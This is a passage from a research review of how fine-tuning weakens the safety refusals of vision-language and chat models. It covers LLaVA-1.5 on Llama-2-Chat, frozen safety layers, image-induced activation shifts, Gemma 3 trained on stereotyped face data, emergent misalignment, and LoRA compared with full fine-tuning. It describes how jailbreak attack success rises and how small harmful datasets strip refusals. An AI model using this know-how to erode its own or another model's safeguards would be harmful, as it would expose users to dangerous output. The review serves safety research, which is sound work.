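Lee and colleagues conclude that the loss comes from the adaptation process itself and not only from data quality, and call it inevitable. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that removing the samples these filters flag does not preserve Llama-2-Chat's refusals. The 44-point rise is about five times the standard deviation that He and colleagues found between runs of Llama-2-Chat on Alpaca, so chance probably doesn't explain it, although the two teams used different tests.

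Lee and colleagues don't report a second Llama-2-Chat trained in the same way on the unfiltered data, so the effect of filtering can't be measured from their results. The run by Qi and colleagues can't serve as that comparison because it used an eighth as many samples, different test requests and a different judge.

The appendix may unintentionally provide an indirect comparison of unfiltered and filtered data. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna v1.5, and attack success on text rose from 11.6 to 58.7 per cent. They present the resulting model as their own, but all four of its published scores are identical to those they give for the released LLaVA-1.5. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match so exactly, so both sets of scores probably come from the same model. If that model is the released one, it was trained on unfiltered data, and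 its rise of 47 points is close to the 44 points for Llama-2-Chat trained on filtered data. Filtering would then seem to have made little difference, though the two models have different backbones.

Another oddity is Vicuna's attack success rate of 11.6 per cent, which makes it almost as safe as Llama-2-Chat on a set of mostly jailbreak prompts. Zong and colleagues found a wide gap between the two models with suffix injection. The kinds of attack differ, but the result is surprising enough that the Vicuna comparison needs repeating.

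The appendix also gives text attack success rates for three other public models: 55.8 per cent for LLaVA-Next, 56.1 for MiniCPM-V-2.6 and 85.5 for Phi-3-Vision. Lee and colleagues take these as signs of a general problem. The figures show only that the three models are unsafe, because there are no scores for the language models inside them to compare with.

Harmful samples that the filters missed could still explain part of the loss. The number of updates suggests that Lee and colleagues used the full LLaVA-1.5 mixture, which includes ShareGPT conversations, and a jailbreak written as innocent-looking role play could easily pass Llama-Guard-3. But Llama-Guard-3 also judged the model's answers, so the rise to 54.4 per cent consists entirely of answers that it labelled unsafe. It should have caught answers of this kind in the training data, so the missed samples would have to work indirectly,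 by teaching compliance in general. The run by Qi and colleagues is further evidence against this explanation, since it used LLaVA-Instruct, which contains no ShareGPT conversations.

Short answers are another possible cause, because the requested answer in nearly half of the LLaVA-1.5 samples is a word, a phrase or a letter. Safety can evidently be lost without them, since Qi and colleagues used conversations and reasoning exercises, without the short-answer sets that the LLaVA team added later. Short answers may still have made the loss larger in the filtered model.

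A change in prompt template is harder to rule out as a cause of the 44-point difference. Llama-2-Chat learned its refusals in conversations with a certain format and system prompt, and LLaVA's software formats each request its own way. Lee and colleagues do not state which template or system prompt they used before and after training. If Llama-2-Chat had a system prompt urging caution before training but not after, some of the difference comes from the missing prompt.

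Lee and colleagues report that the released LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.3 per cent of the safe XSTest prompts, but the rate calculated from Zong and colleagues' figures is 8.8 per cent for the same model and prompts. The 16.5-point difference must come from the set-up or how each team counted refusals.

The template can't explain everything, though, because attack success kept rising during training, when the team presumably used one template throughout. Qi and colleagues also kept the system prompt constant and still found a loss of safety.

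Lee and colleagues used half as many samples per update as the LLaVA team, at the same learning rate, so their model took twice as many steps. This probably made little difference. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat on Alpaca, 16.1 per cent of answers got the top harm score with 128 samples per update, and 15.8 per cent did with 64. Raising the learning rate to 0.00005 had a much larger effect, increasing those shares to 34.2 and 31.5 per cent.

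The claim that the cause is specific to vision is the least supported part of the conclusion. Isolating the effect of the images would require training one copy of Llama-2-Chat on the LLaVA samples and another on the same questions and answers, with written descriptions instead of pictures. Neither team did this. The similar results for Alpaca and LLaVA-Instruct suggest that both copies would lose about the same amount of their safety training, and that the main cause is further fine-tuning on data without refusals.

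### Safety layers

Lee and colleagues also looked for where in the network the refusals are lost. They relied on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), which describes a group of "safety layers" that a chat model needs to recognise and refuse harmful requests. As a remedy, the paper proposes freezing only these layers during fine-tuning. Llama-2-Chat has 32 layers, numbered from 0, and its safety layers are 6 to 14.

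The team gave harmful questions to the original chat model and to versions saved during the image-text training. At each layer, they compared the two models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a layer passes on, at the last token. Their measure was cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have no direction in common. The similarity was close to 1 in the first layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in deeper layers. It fell gradually during training but was already fairly low in the safety layers after 400 updates.

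Lee and colleagues describe this in their abstract as an analysis of weights, but they compared hidden states. Each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so a change in layer 3 alters the hidden states in layer 20 even if layer 20's weights stay the same. If every layer had changed a little, one would expect similarity to fall with depth. The low values in layers 6 to 14 therefore do not show that the weights there changed more than in other layers, and similarity was even lower in the deeper layers.

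The comparison also lacks a control with harmless questions. If the similarity fell just as far for a question about cooking, the training would have changed how the model processes all text, not safety in particular. A model that complies also has different hidden states from one that refuses, so the low similarity may partly reflect the loss of refusals. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement needs further investigation.

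The team repeated the training with different groups of layers frozen. This is a better test because it changes the supposed cause. The table gives attack success, refusals and accuracy in per cent.

| Measure | No layers frozen | Layers 0–5 frozen | Layers 6–14 frozen | Layers 15–31 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, text | 58.6 | 65.3 | 41.3 | 61.6 |
| Attack success, images | 97.3 | 98.4 | 91.5 | 97.9 |
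| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 25.1 | 21.3 | 27.4 | 26.1 |
| Accuracy on vision tests | 64.3 | 65.1 | 65.2 | 48.3 |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 was the only option that lowered the attack success rate on text, and it did not reduce accuracy on the vision tests. Freezing the last 17 layers did not help, so the number of frozen layers can't be the reason. These models all take images and presumably received the same prompts, so a changed template can't explain the difference between them either.

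The size of the benefit from freezing layers is uncertain. The model with no frozen layers should be the same one that had a 54.4 per cent attack success rate on text, but its rate here is 58.6. Its three safety figures are within 0.2 points of those for the Vicuna-based model, so the two models' figures may have been mixed up. Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered the rate by 17 points if the starting rate was 58.6 per cent, or by 13 if it was 54.4. Variation between training runs could account for much of either drop, and Lee and colleagues report only one run for each version.

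A similar experiment with Vicuna gives some support, with a fall from 58.7 to 47.6 per cent. But if the unfrozen Vicuna model was the released LLaVA-1.5, part of this improvement could come from filtering or other training differences.

Freezing the safety layers prevented at most about a third of the loss on text. The remaining rate of 41.3 per cent is four times that of Llama-2-Chat. Layers 6 to 14 seem to matter more than others, but they don't contain the whole safety mechanism. Even when frozen, they receive altered input from layers 0 to 5, and trained layers process their output.

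### How an image weakens refusals without changing the weights

Freezing layers 6 to 14 helped much less on the image tests, where attack success stayed above 90 per cent. Lee and colleagues infer that Llama-2-Chat's safety training mainly covers text, so preserving it does little to protect against harmful images. Several other studies examine how an image changes a model's activations while the model processes a request. This effect doesn't require any change to the backbone's weights, so it differs from the loss that text-only tests measure.

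*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) reported that requests with images produce activations away from the region that text produces, and that the backbone's refusals do not carry over to the new region. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined the direction of this shift in the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. The team collected harmful and harmless requests with related images, then made a text version of each by replacing the image with a caption from a vision-language model.

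For each layer, the team trained a linear classifier to tell from the activations whether a request was harmful. On text requests, it was about 90 per cent accurate in the middle layers. A classifier trained and tested on the versions with images was only about 65 per cent accurate. When the team applied the text classifier to requests with images, it labelled about 95 per cent of the harmless requests as safe, but also about 70 per cent of the harmful ones.

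The 90 per cent for text shows that the activations of LLaVA-1.5's backbone still separate harmful text from harmless text after full fine-tuning, which agrees with the nearly unchanged d′ on XSTest. The separation itself is worse with images. Some of the difference may come from the captions, which can name a danger that the picture only shows. But a vision-language model wrote the captions from the same pictures, so such a model can at least extract the information.

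A text classifier could fail on images simply because the activations are unfamiliar. To test whether the shift relates to safety, Zou and colleagues defined two directions:

s = average activation for safe text − average activation for unsafe text

m = average activation for unsafe requests with images − average activation for the same requests as text

The cosine similarity of m and s measures how far the image moves a harmful request towards the "safe" side. The team calculated it for groups of harmful requests, including ones with a blank image, and found that groups with higher similarity also had higher attack success rates. This is a correlation over a handful of groups, two of which the team formed by separating successful attacks from failed ones.

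Their correction method, ShiftDC, provides a more direct test. It removes the part of the image-induced shift that lies along s,

(m · s / |s|²) s,

and leaves the rest, which contains what the model needs to describe the picture. Zou and colleagues report that this made five vision-language models as safe as their backbones or safer, without any training and without reducing their usefulness. If the correction restores refusals while the weights stay the same, the shift must have been suppressing them.

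The result for MiniGPT-4 separates the two effects most clearly. MiniGPT-4's backbone was frozen, so training cannot have erased any refusals from it, yet images shifted its activations in the same way as in LLaVA-1.5. The text tests of Lee and colleagues contain no image, so such a shift cannot have caused the rise from 10.4 to 54.4 per cent. Their image tests, and Qi and colleagues' test with noise, may involve both effects.

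Zou and colleagues doubt that training has a large effect, citing two studies in which the fine-tuned backbone of a vision-language model was almost as safe as the original. Li and colleagues' result for LLaVA-1.5 on text agrees. But Lee and colleagues' filtered model and both text-only tests of MiniGPT-v2 show a clear loss of safety for Llama-2-Chat.

The shift depends partly on training, because the connecting layer determines which vectors the backbone receives for an image. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) measured the gap between image vectors and word vectors in several models and found that models with a larger gap tended to be less safe. The gap appeared during the initial image-text training, which corresponds to stage 1 in LLaVA, and persisted through later fine-tuning. The proposed remedy, ReGap, penalises the gap during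 that first stage. Even if a developer freezes the backbone throughout, training the connecting layer can therefore make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests that include images.

Other methods target more specific parts of the network. *Internal Activation Revision* (2025) trains classifiers on individual attention heads, the units that relate tokens to one another, and uses the results to adjust activations while the model answers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adjusts both the text side and the image side, arguing that correcting only one is not enough because some unsafe behaviour arises from their interaction.

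Changing activations can in principle restore refusals to text-only requests too, but a method like ShiftDC cannot, because it removes only the shift that an image causes. A text-only request has no such shift, so the correction would not change the 54.4 per cent attack success rate of Lee and colleagues' model.

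## Gemma 3 tuned on a small set of biased image-text pairs

In the earlier experiments, chat models refused fewer harmful requests after developers trained them to use images. Many developers now fine-tune a finished vision-language model for their own tasks. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) measured how much a small harmful dataset can damage such a model's safety alignment.

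The experiment used the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which Google had already trained on images and text, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpfulness, safety and following instructions. The model could already use images, so any loss of safety must come from the later fine-tuning. Testing the model before that fine-tuning also gives a baseline for questions with images, which Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat could not provide.

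### Training on stereotypes about faces

Gulati and Raval made about 1,800 image-text pairs, each combining a face photograph with a question that invites prejudice, such as whether a teenager is already involved in street crime. The photographs come from UTKFace, a public collection of more than 20,000 faces labelled with age, gender and ethnicity. For each question, large language models wrote a harmful answer full of racial stereotypes and a safe answer that declines to judge by appearance.

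The main runs used 1,500 examples with the harmful answers. Gemma trained on each example once, in batches of four, for a total of 375 updates. The learning rate was 0.0002, and the LoRA rank ranged from 8 to 256. Unlike LLaVA's training, this training modified the image encoder as well as the language model, so it could also change how the model processes images.

The test consisted of 250 ordinary questions about photographs, taken from LLaVA's instruction data, and 150 text questions on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. Neither set overlaps with the subject of the training. The test measures how much harmful content a model produces without being asked, whereas most of the earlier tests counted how often a model complied with harmful requests. Its scores are therefore not attack success rates, and a model that does well on it could still comply with such requests.

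### A judge that keeps the worst of three answers

Gemma answered every question three times, and a judge model, GLM-4.6V, scored each answer from 0 (no problem) to 100 (catastrophic). Gulati and Raval then took the worst score for each question and averaged those scores over all the questions.

This selection raises the figures. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability q each time, the chance of at least one in three is

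1 − (1 − q)³

If q is 30 per cent, the chance is 66 per cent. The rank-128 model averages 70.71 when only the worst answers are counted and 55.23 when all three are. Gulati and Raval report the same trends with both ways of averaging, so counting only the worst answers exaggerates the effect but does not create it.

The judge is also instructed to choose the higher range when in doubt and to treat misrepresenting the image as a possible sign of misalignment. In one published example, the tuned model described a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the picture and scored 95. Some of the rise may therefore come from damaged vision instead of bias or malice. A test of ordinary visual accuracy before and after training would show how much, but Gulati and Raval report none.

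### Scores by rank, with and without images

The table gives the average worst-of-three scores.

| Model | Questions with images | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Gemma 3 | 1.37 ± 0.33 | – |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 39.12 ± 1.51 | 1.19 ± 0.52 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 70.71 ± 1.22 | 41.19 ± 2.51 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 71.38 ± 1.14 | – |

On questions with images, misalignment seems to level off by rank 128, although Gulati and Raval conclude that it rises steadily with rank. The difference between ranks 128 and 256 is only 0.67 points. If the margins are standard errors over the questions, as their size suggests, this is less than half the standard error of the difference. The margins do not cover variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

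A developer who tested the rank-8 model only on text would have found nothing wrong with it. Gulati and Raval suggest that the model combines information from the image and the text when it produces harmful answers, and they warn that text-only tests may badly underestimate the damage from fine-tuning.

A simpler possible explanation is that Gemma learned to answer this way mainly when it receives a photograph, because every training example included one. Many of the test photographs probably also show people, which would let the model repeat the stereotypes it had learned. Training another copy on the same questions and answers without the photographs, and scoring test pictures with and without people separately, would help decide between these explanations. An image alone can't be the reason, because the untuned model scored only 1.37 with images.

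### A repeated figure in the test of harmful share

Gulati and Raval also varied the share of harmful examples at rank 128, filling the rest of the dataset with benign ones. They report a score of 39.12 with 10 per cent harmful data (about 150 examples) and 70.71 with 100 per cent, so ten times as much harmful data less than doubled the score. They conclude that even a small share does substantial damage.

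The score for 10 per cent harmful data at rank 128 is identical to the score for fully harmful data at rank 8, including the margin of 1.51. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on both score and margin, so one pair of values was probably copied by mistake. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, had 11 figures. A copy with 12, presumably a revision, still has identical values for the two conditions.

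Text-only scores also rose with rank, from 1.19 to 41.19, so the trend does not depend on the disputed value. The claim about small amounts of harmful data is less certain. If the error is in the experiment behind that claim, the paper's only printed score for a mixed dataset is wrong, and so is the increase of about 29 times over the untuned model.

Even if the score is correct, it is weak evidence about LLaVA-1.5, whose share of flagged samples was about 270 times smaller. The harmful examples in the Gemma data also all train the model to give the same kind of answer.

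### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the spread of harmful behaviour from a narrow subject to unrelated ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing code with security flaws. The tuned models also gave toxic answers to general questions. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as teaching material.

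The rate of misaligned answers varies a lot between models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites about 20 per cent for GPT-4o in the original work and 4.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. These are shares of answers, so they can't be compared with Gemma's average severity scores.

One explanation is that a model already contains a representation of a badly behaved character from its pretraining, and that narrow harmful training strengthens it. Drake and Eberstadt tested this in text-only Qwen2.5 models. They computed a direction in the network's activations by subtracting the average for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones. Removing that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice lowered its misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent. Adding a direction taken from one model to another that shared only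 its pretraining produced 2.83 per cent misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. The direction therefore affects misaligned behaviour but doesn't fully account for it.

The same study suggests that emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals after harmless training. Drake and Eberstadt measured how strongly further fine-tuning reversed the direction from Qwen's base model to its instruction-tuned version. The reversal was about equally strong for secure and insecure code, and for LoRA and full fine-tuning, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80. Only LoRA on insecure code also moved the model towards the badly behaved character.

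If refusals depend on that first direction, harmless data could weaken them without making a model produce toxic remarks unprompted. This would fit the results for Llama-2-Chat on filtered image-text data. But Drake and Eberstadt scored answers to eight harmless questions, not compliance with harmful requests, so the link to refusals is a guess.

### Ten components of the activations

Gulati and Raval looked for a similarly simple structure in Gemma. They collected the activations for the tuned model's misaligned answers at a given layer and used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The share of the variation captured by the first k directions is

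ρ(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

where the σ values measure the strength of each direction, in descending order, and r is here the total number of directions. The first ten captured 60 to 70 per cent. In the image encoder, fewer than five held most of the variation.

Gulati and Raval infer that the harmful behaviour is confined to a small part of the activation space, but their calculation does not isolate that behaviour. It uses the tuned model's activations, which also encode the subject of the question, the length of the answer and everything else the network is processing. A few directions might dominate the untuned model's activations just as strongly. A better test would apply the method to the difference between the two models' activations, or to the untuned model as a control.

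Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. They found moderate to high overlap between the changes on training prompts and those on unrelated test prompts. This supports the idea that narrow training changes something the model also uses on other subjects, but it does not show that ten directions are enough to describe that change.

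### Benign retraining and steering

Gulati and Raval tried two remedies on the rank-128 model. The first was to fine-tune it again on about 2,000 safe examples from BeaverTails-V, an image-text safety dataset. They chose examples on a subject unrelated to the faces because they assumed that a developer repairing a model would not know what harmful data it had seen. The score on questions with images fell from 70.71 to 40.79, which removed about 43 per cent of the rise above the untuned model's score.

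Retraining on harmless data may look more effective than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and found that fast recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Gulati and Raval report no control for length, so if the BeaverTails-V answers differ in length from the face answers, some of Gemma's improvement could reflect a change of style.

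The second remedy, steering, leaves the weights alone and corrects the activations while the model answers. At a chosen layer, Gulati and Raval averaged the difference between the tuned and untuned models over a set of prompts:

c = average of (h_tuned − h_untuned)

They then replaced each activation h in the tuned model with h − αc, where α is the strength of the correction and is unrelated to LoRA's scaling constant.

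| Strength α | Layer 20 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 70.71 | 70.71 |
| 1.1 | 55.34 | 55.32 |
| 1.7 | 50.36 | 69.09 |

Setting α to −0.5 at layer 20, which pushes the model further in the harmful direction, raised the score to 79.17, so the direction has some effect on the behaviour. But at an α of 1.1, the correction subtracts slightly more than the whole average difference at that layer, and the score was still about 55. Much of the harm must therefore depend on changes that vary from question to question or that later layers add.

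At best, steering lowered the score to 50.36, which removes about 29 per cent of the rise, less than benign retraining does. Stronger steering is risky because the score at layer 25 rose again at a strength of 1.7, which Gulati and Raval attribute to less coherent answers.

### What the rank sweep implies for full fine-tuning

Higher LoRA ranks train more parameters, and in Gemma they did more harm. If that trend continued, full fine-tuning would do the most harm, but Gulati and Raval did not test it. In LLaVA-1.5, however, the fully fine-tuned versions were safer on text than the LoRA versions.

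The sweep also changes more than the number of parameters. Gulati and Raval kept the learning rate fixed and set LoRA's scaling constant equal to the rank, so the factor α/r in front of BA was always 1. By the same calculation as for LLaVA, the typical first change in an entry of a weight matrix is then proportional to

(α/r) × √r × learning rate = √r × learning rate

The first step is thus √16 = 4 times as large at rank 128 as at rank 8, and about 5.7 times as large at rank 256. With only 375 updates, the low-rank models may have learned less of the harmful data. Choosing the best learning rate for each rank, or comparing models that had learned the face data equally well, would separate the effect of rank from that of step size.

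Drake and Eberstadt found the opposite trend when they trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on insecure code. The table gives the share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 7.4 |
| 32 | 5.1 |
| 64 | 1.3 |

Full fine-tuning on the same data gave about 0.3 per cent. The higher-rank models answered with code more often, but this does not explain the trend, since the share of coherent prose answers that were misaligned also fell, from 15.8 to 3.1 per cent.

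Their version of LoRA multiplies BA by α/√r instead of α/r. If they kept α fixed across the ranks, the first update to each weight was typically the same size at every rank. This difference in scaling could be one reason the two studies disagree.

The data probably matter too. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn the new coding habit separately, as a model with more trainable capacity can, so training strengthens the badly behaved character instead. This explanation applies to insecure code, which contains no open sign of harmful intention. When they fully fine-tuned on openly harmful medical advice, about 22 per cent of answers were misaligned. The stereotypes in the Gemma data are just as open, so full fine-tuning on them could plausibly do a lot of damage.

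Results also vary with model size. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models stayed at or below about 2 per cent at every rank on insecure code. We therefore cannot assume that a new model and dataset will show either a rising or a falling trend with rank.

### Harmless fine-tuning of other finished models

Most people who fine-tune a vision-language model do not use deliberately harmful data. The closest evidence on ordinary fine-tuning comes from reasoning models, which developers make by training a finished vision-language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Here, "harmless" describes data that the developers chose for teaching reasoning, though some samples may not have passed a safety filter.

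*SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five reasoning models with the models they were built on. Responses containing a refusal phrase scored 0, and GPT-4o-mini rated the harm in the rest from 0 to 5. The table shows the average scores over ten subjects from MM-SafetyBench, for plain text requests and for requests with the harmful content in an image.

| Original model → reasoning model | Plain text | Harmful image |
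|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL → R1-Onevision | 1.5 → 3.6 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL → MM-Eureka | 1.5 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 3.9 |
| Qwen2-VL → Mulberry | 1.2 → 3.3 | 3.9 → 4.3 |
| Llama-3-LLaVA → Mulberry | 1.7 → 3.4 | 3.8 → 3.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision → Mulberry | 2.3 → 2.0 | 2.5 → 3.4 |

Four of the five models became much less safe on plain text after fine-tuning. Except for Llama 3.2 Vision, the original models were already unsafe with harmful images, so their safety had less room to decline there. Fang and colleagues count ratings of 4 and 5 as successful attacks and report that the average success rate rose from 28.22 to 59.52 per cent, which seems to refer to the plain text requests.

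Some of this rise comes from the reasoning steps, which can contain harmful material even when the final answer does not. Counting only the final answers, the rise was 25.89 points instead of 31.30. Fang and colleagues also used a prompt template to make the reasoning models separate their thinking from their answers. The original models wrote no such steps, so a difference in prompts may explain part of the remaining rise.

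Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a wider set of models in *Think in Safety*. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for some of them, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. JailBreakV combines jailbreak prompts with images.

| Original model → reasoning model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B → LLaVA-CoT | 55.80 → 84.80 | 38.45 → 72.26 | 5.71 → 33.57 |
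| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B → LlamaV-o1 | 55.80 → 59.40 | 38.45 → 53.93 | 5.71 → 13.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B → R1-Onevision | 67.20 → 72.20 | 66.49 → 79.57 | 12.50 → 32.14 |
| InternVL2.5 8B → MM-Eureka | 71.40 → 72.20 | 59.64 → 60.12 | 15.00 → 11.79 |

LLaVA-CoT and LlamaV-o1 start from the same model, but LLaVA-CoT lost far more safety, so the amount of damage depends heavily on the data or the training method. MM-Eureka learned to reason with almost no loss of safety on these tests, although the version built on Qwen2.5-VL became less safe in Fang and colleagues' comparison.

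Lou and colleagues also replaced the images with written captions. With captions, the attack success rate on JailBreakV was 44.29 per cent for Llama 3.2 Vision and 40.36 per cent for LLaVA-CoT. On MM-SafetyBench, the rates were 58.52 and 60.06 per cent. The large difference between the two models appeared only with images. Llama 3.2 Vision seems more cautious when an image is present, and the reasoning training removed much of that caution. Fang and colleagues' results for the Mulberry version of Llama 3.2 Vision show a similar pattern, with more harm on image requests but slightly less on plain text.

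R1-Onevision, in contrast, was less safe than Qwen2.5-VL either way. With captions, its rate was 65.02 per cent on MM-SafetyBench and 23.21 per cent on JailBreakV, compared with 48.21 and 6.79 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL. A developer who fine-tunes a finished vision-language model therefore has to test both kinds of request, because the model can become less safe on one and not the other.

Reasoning can also help a model notice danger. On SIUO, where a request becomes risky only when combined with its image, Kimi-VL's safety score rose from 25.00 to 35.93 per cent in its reasoning version. But its attack success rates on the three jailbreak tests also rose, by 7 to 14 points. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) attributes such losses to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers above safety. It proposes steering the model during the first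 reasoning steps, and reports much better resistance to jailbreaks with reasoning ability preserved.

Fine-tuning can even make a model safer without examples of refusal. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated 700 threatening images, with elements such as warning signs and surveillance cameras, and wrote 4,200 neutral questions and answers about them. They trained several models, including Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-1.5, on this set with rank-128 LoRA, and reported lower attack success rates and less over-refusal. They found the same for Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 Vision.

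Yang and colleagues think that the threatening pictures teach a model to be vigilant. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and its cautious tone may also have contributed. Repeating the training with ordinary pictures would test this. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002, a tenth of Gulati and Raval's. At rank 128, safety fell sharply in one Gemma 3 experiment and rose in another, but the two used different data, learning rates and tests.

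## LoRA and full fine-tuning compared in text-only models

LoRA made LLaVA-1.5 less safe on harmful text than full fine-tuning did, but this result comes from only two pairs of training runs, and the learning rates within each pair probably differed tenfold. The effect of LoRA itself is easier to isolate in text-only models, because they have no connecting layer and the original chat model can be tested on the same prompts as the fine-tuned one. Few researchers have trained a text model both ways and measured its refusals, and most of those who did were trying to add refusals rather than measure how many the model lost.

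### The same harmful examples with both methods

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. Each run used a learning rate of 0.00005 and made five passes through the data with five samples per update, for 100 updates. The LoRA adapters had rank 8 and changed only two of the matrices in each attention layer.

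The team tested the models on Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions and scored the responses using the same GPT-4 harm scale and a phrase list. GPT-4 also graded the models' answers on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation.

| Measure | Llama-2-Chat | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm score (1–5) | 1.06 | 4.66 | 4.71 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 3.03 | 95.76 | 95.45 |
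| MT-Bench (1–10) | 6.31 | 4.54 | 4.33 |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning weakened safety more, but the harm scores differ by only 0.05 (they report 0.1). LoRA had the slightly higher attack success rate, equivalent to 316 successful attacks against 315 for full fine-tuning if the test used the original 330 instructions. Both models answered almost every instruction, so the test could not have shown one method to be much worse than the other.

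The result shows that training few weights gives no protection. Adapters of this size have about 4.2 million trained weights, less than 0.1 per cent of the model. LoRA's first steps were also smaller. By the same calculation as for LLaVA, its first update changes a typical weight by about 0.025 × α/r times as much as full fine-tuning does at the same learning rate, or 3 to 10 per cent as much for an α/r between 1 and 4.

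Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment could show a difference between the two methods, and LoRA did more harm than full fine-tuning in their largest model. However, they did not test refusals.

Another LoRA experiment by Hsu and colleagues more closely resembles training on LLaVA's data, which contain a few harmful samples among many harmless ones. They mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 harmless ones that teach the model to summarise dialogues. The attack success rate was 45.45 per cent, compared with 9.70 per cent after training on the summaries alone. The harmless examples therefore weakened the effect of the harmful data but did not cancel it. There are no results for full fine-tuning on this mixture, so it is unclear whether LoRA learned the harmful examples more easily than full fine-tuning would have.

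### LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA on harmless data

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety four chat models lost when fine-tuned on Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions. They compared LoRA with two variants, DoRA and PiSSA. DoRA adds separate trainable parameters that adjust the size of the weights. PiSSA starts its two small matrices from the strongest components of the original weight matrix, whereas LoRA starts one with random numbers and the other with zeros.

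All the models were trained for one pass over the data at a learning rate of 0.0002, with 16 samples per update. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama-Guard-3 labelled unsafe when the models were given harmful AdvBench requests. Each cell shows the results at LoRA ranks 16 and 32.

| Model | Before | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0.0 | 23.7 / 31.7 | 23.7 / 25.3 | 31.7 / 35.7 |
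| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 0.0 | 15.7 / 13.8 | 18.8 / 16.7 | 17.4 / 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 11.7 / 8.7 | 10.1 / 9.4 | 13.8 / 14.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 47.8 | 82.5 / 71.7 | 64.5 / 66.7 | 83.3 / 86.9 |

Every model became less safe with every method. The test used about 150 requests (30 per cent of AdvBench), so differences of a few points between methods mean little. Rank had no consistent effect. Doubling the rank raised LoRA's rate for the smallest Llama model but lowered it for the other three models. This is further evidence against a general rule like the one Gulati and Raval drew from Gemma 3.

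The amount of damage also depended on the data. After LoRA training at ranks from 16 to 64 on 15,000 commonsense questions, Llama-2-Chat gave unsafe answers to only 5.8 to 8.5 per cent of the requests.

To find out why refusals weakened, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the original model's activations to recognise harmful prompts paired with safe answers. When they applied these classifiers to the LoRA models, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points in every layer. This shows that the activations changed, but the LoRA models may still encode what the classifiers were trained to recognise, along different directions.

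Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that if harmless prompts activate some of the same weights that produce refusals, the gradients from harmless data will disturb those weights during training. Full fine-tuning follows gradients from the same data, so the argument explains why LoRA is not safe but doesn't imply that LoRA is less safe than full fine-tuning.

### Using LoRA to teach refusals

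Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods for the opposite purpose, adding refusals without losing other abilities. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, they trained three chat models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. In the table, attack success is the share of answers to the WildJailbreak test that Llama-Guard-2 labelled unsafe, and MATH-500 is a mathematics test.

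| Model and training | Attack success (%) | MMLU (%) | MATH-500 (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 7.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 6.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.80 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 7.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 6.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 0.45 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 7.31 |
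| Mistral 7B, original | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 6.55 |
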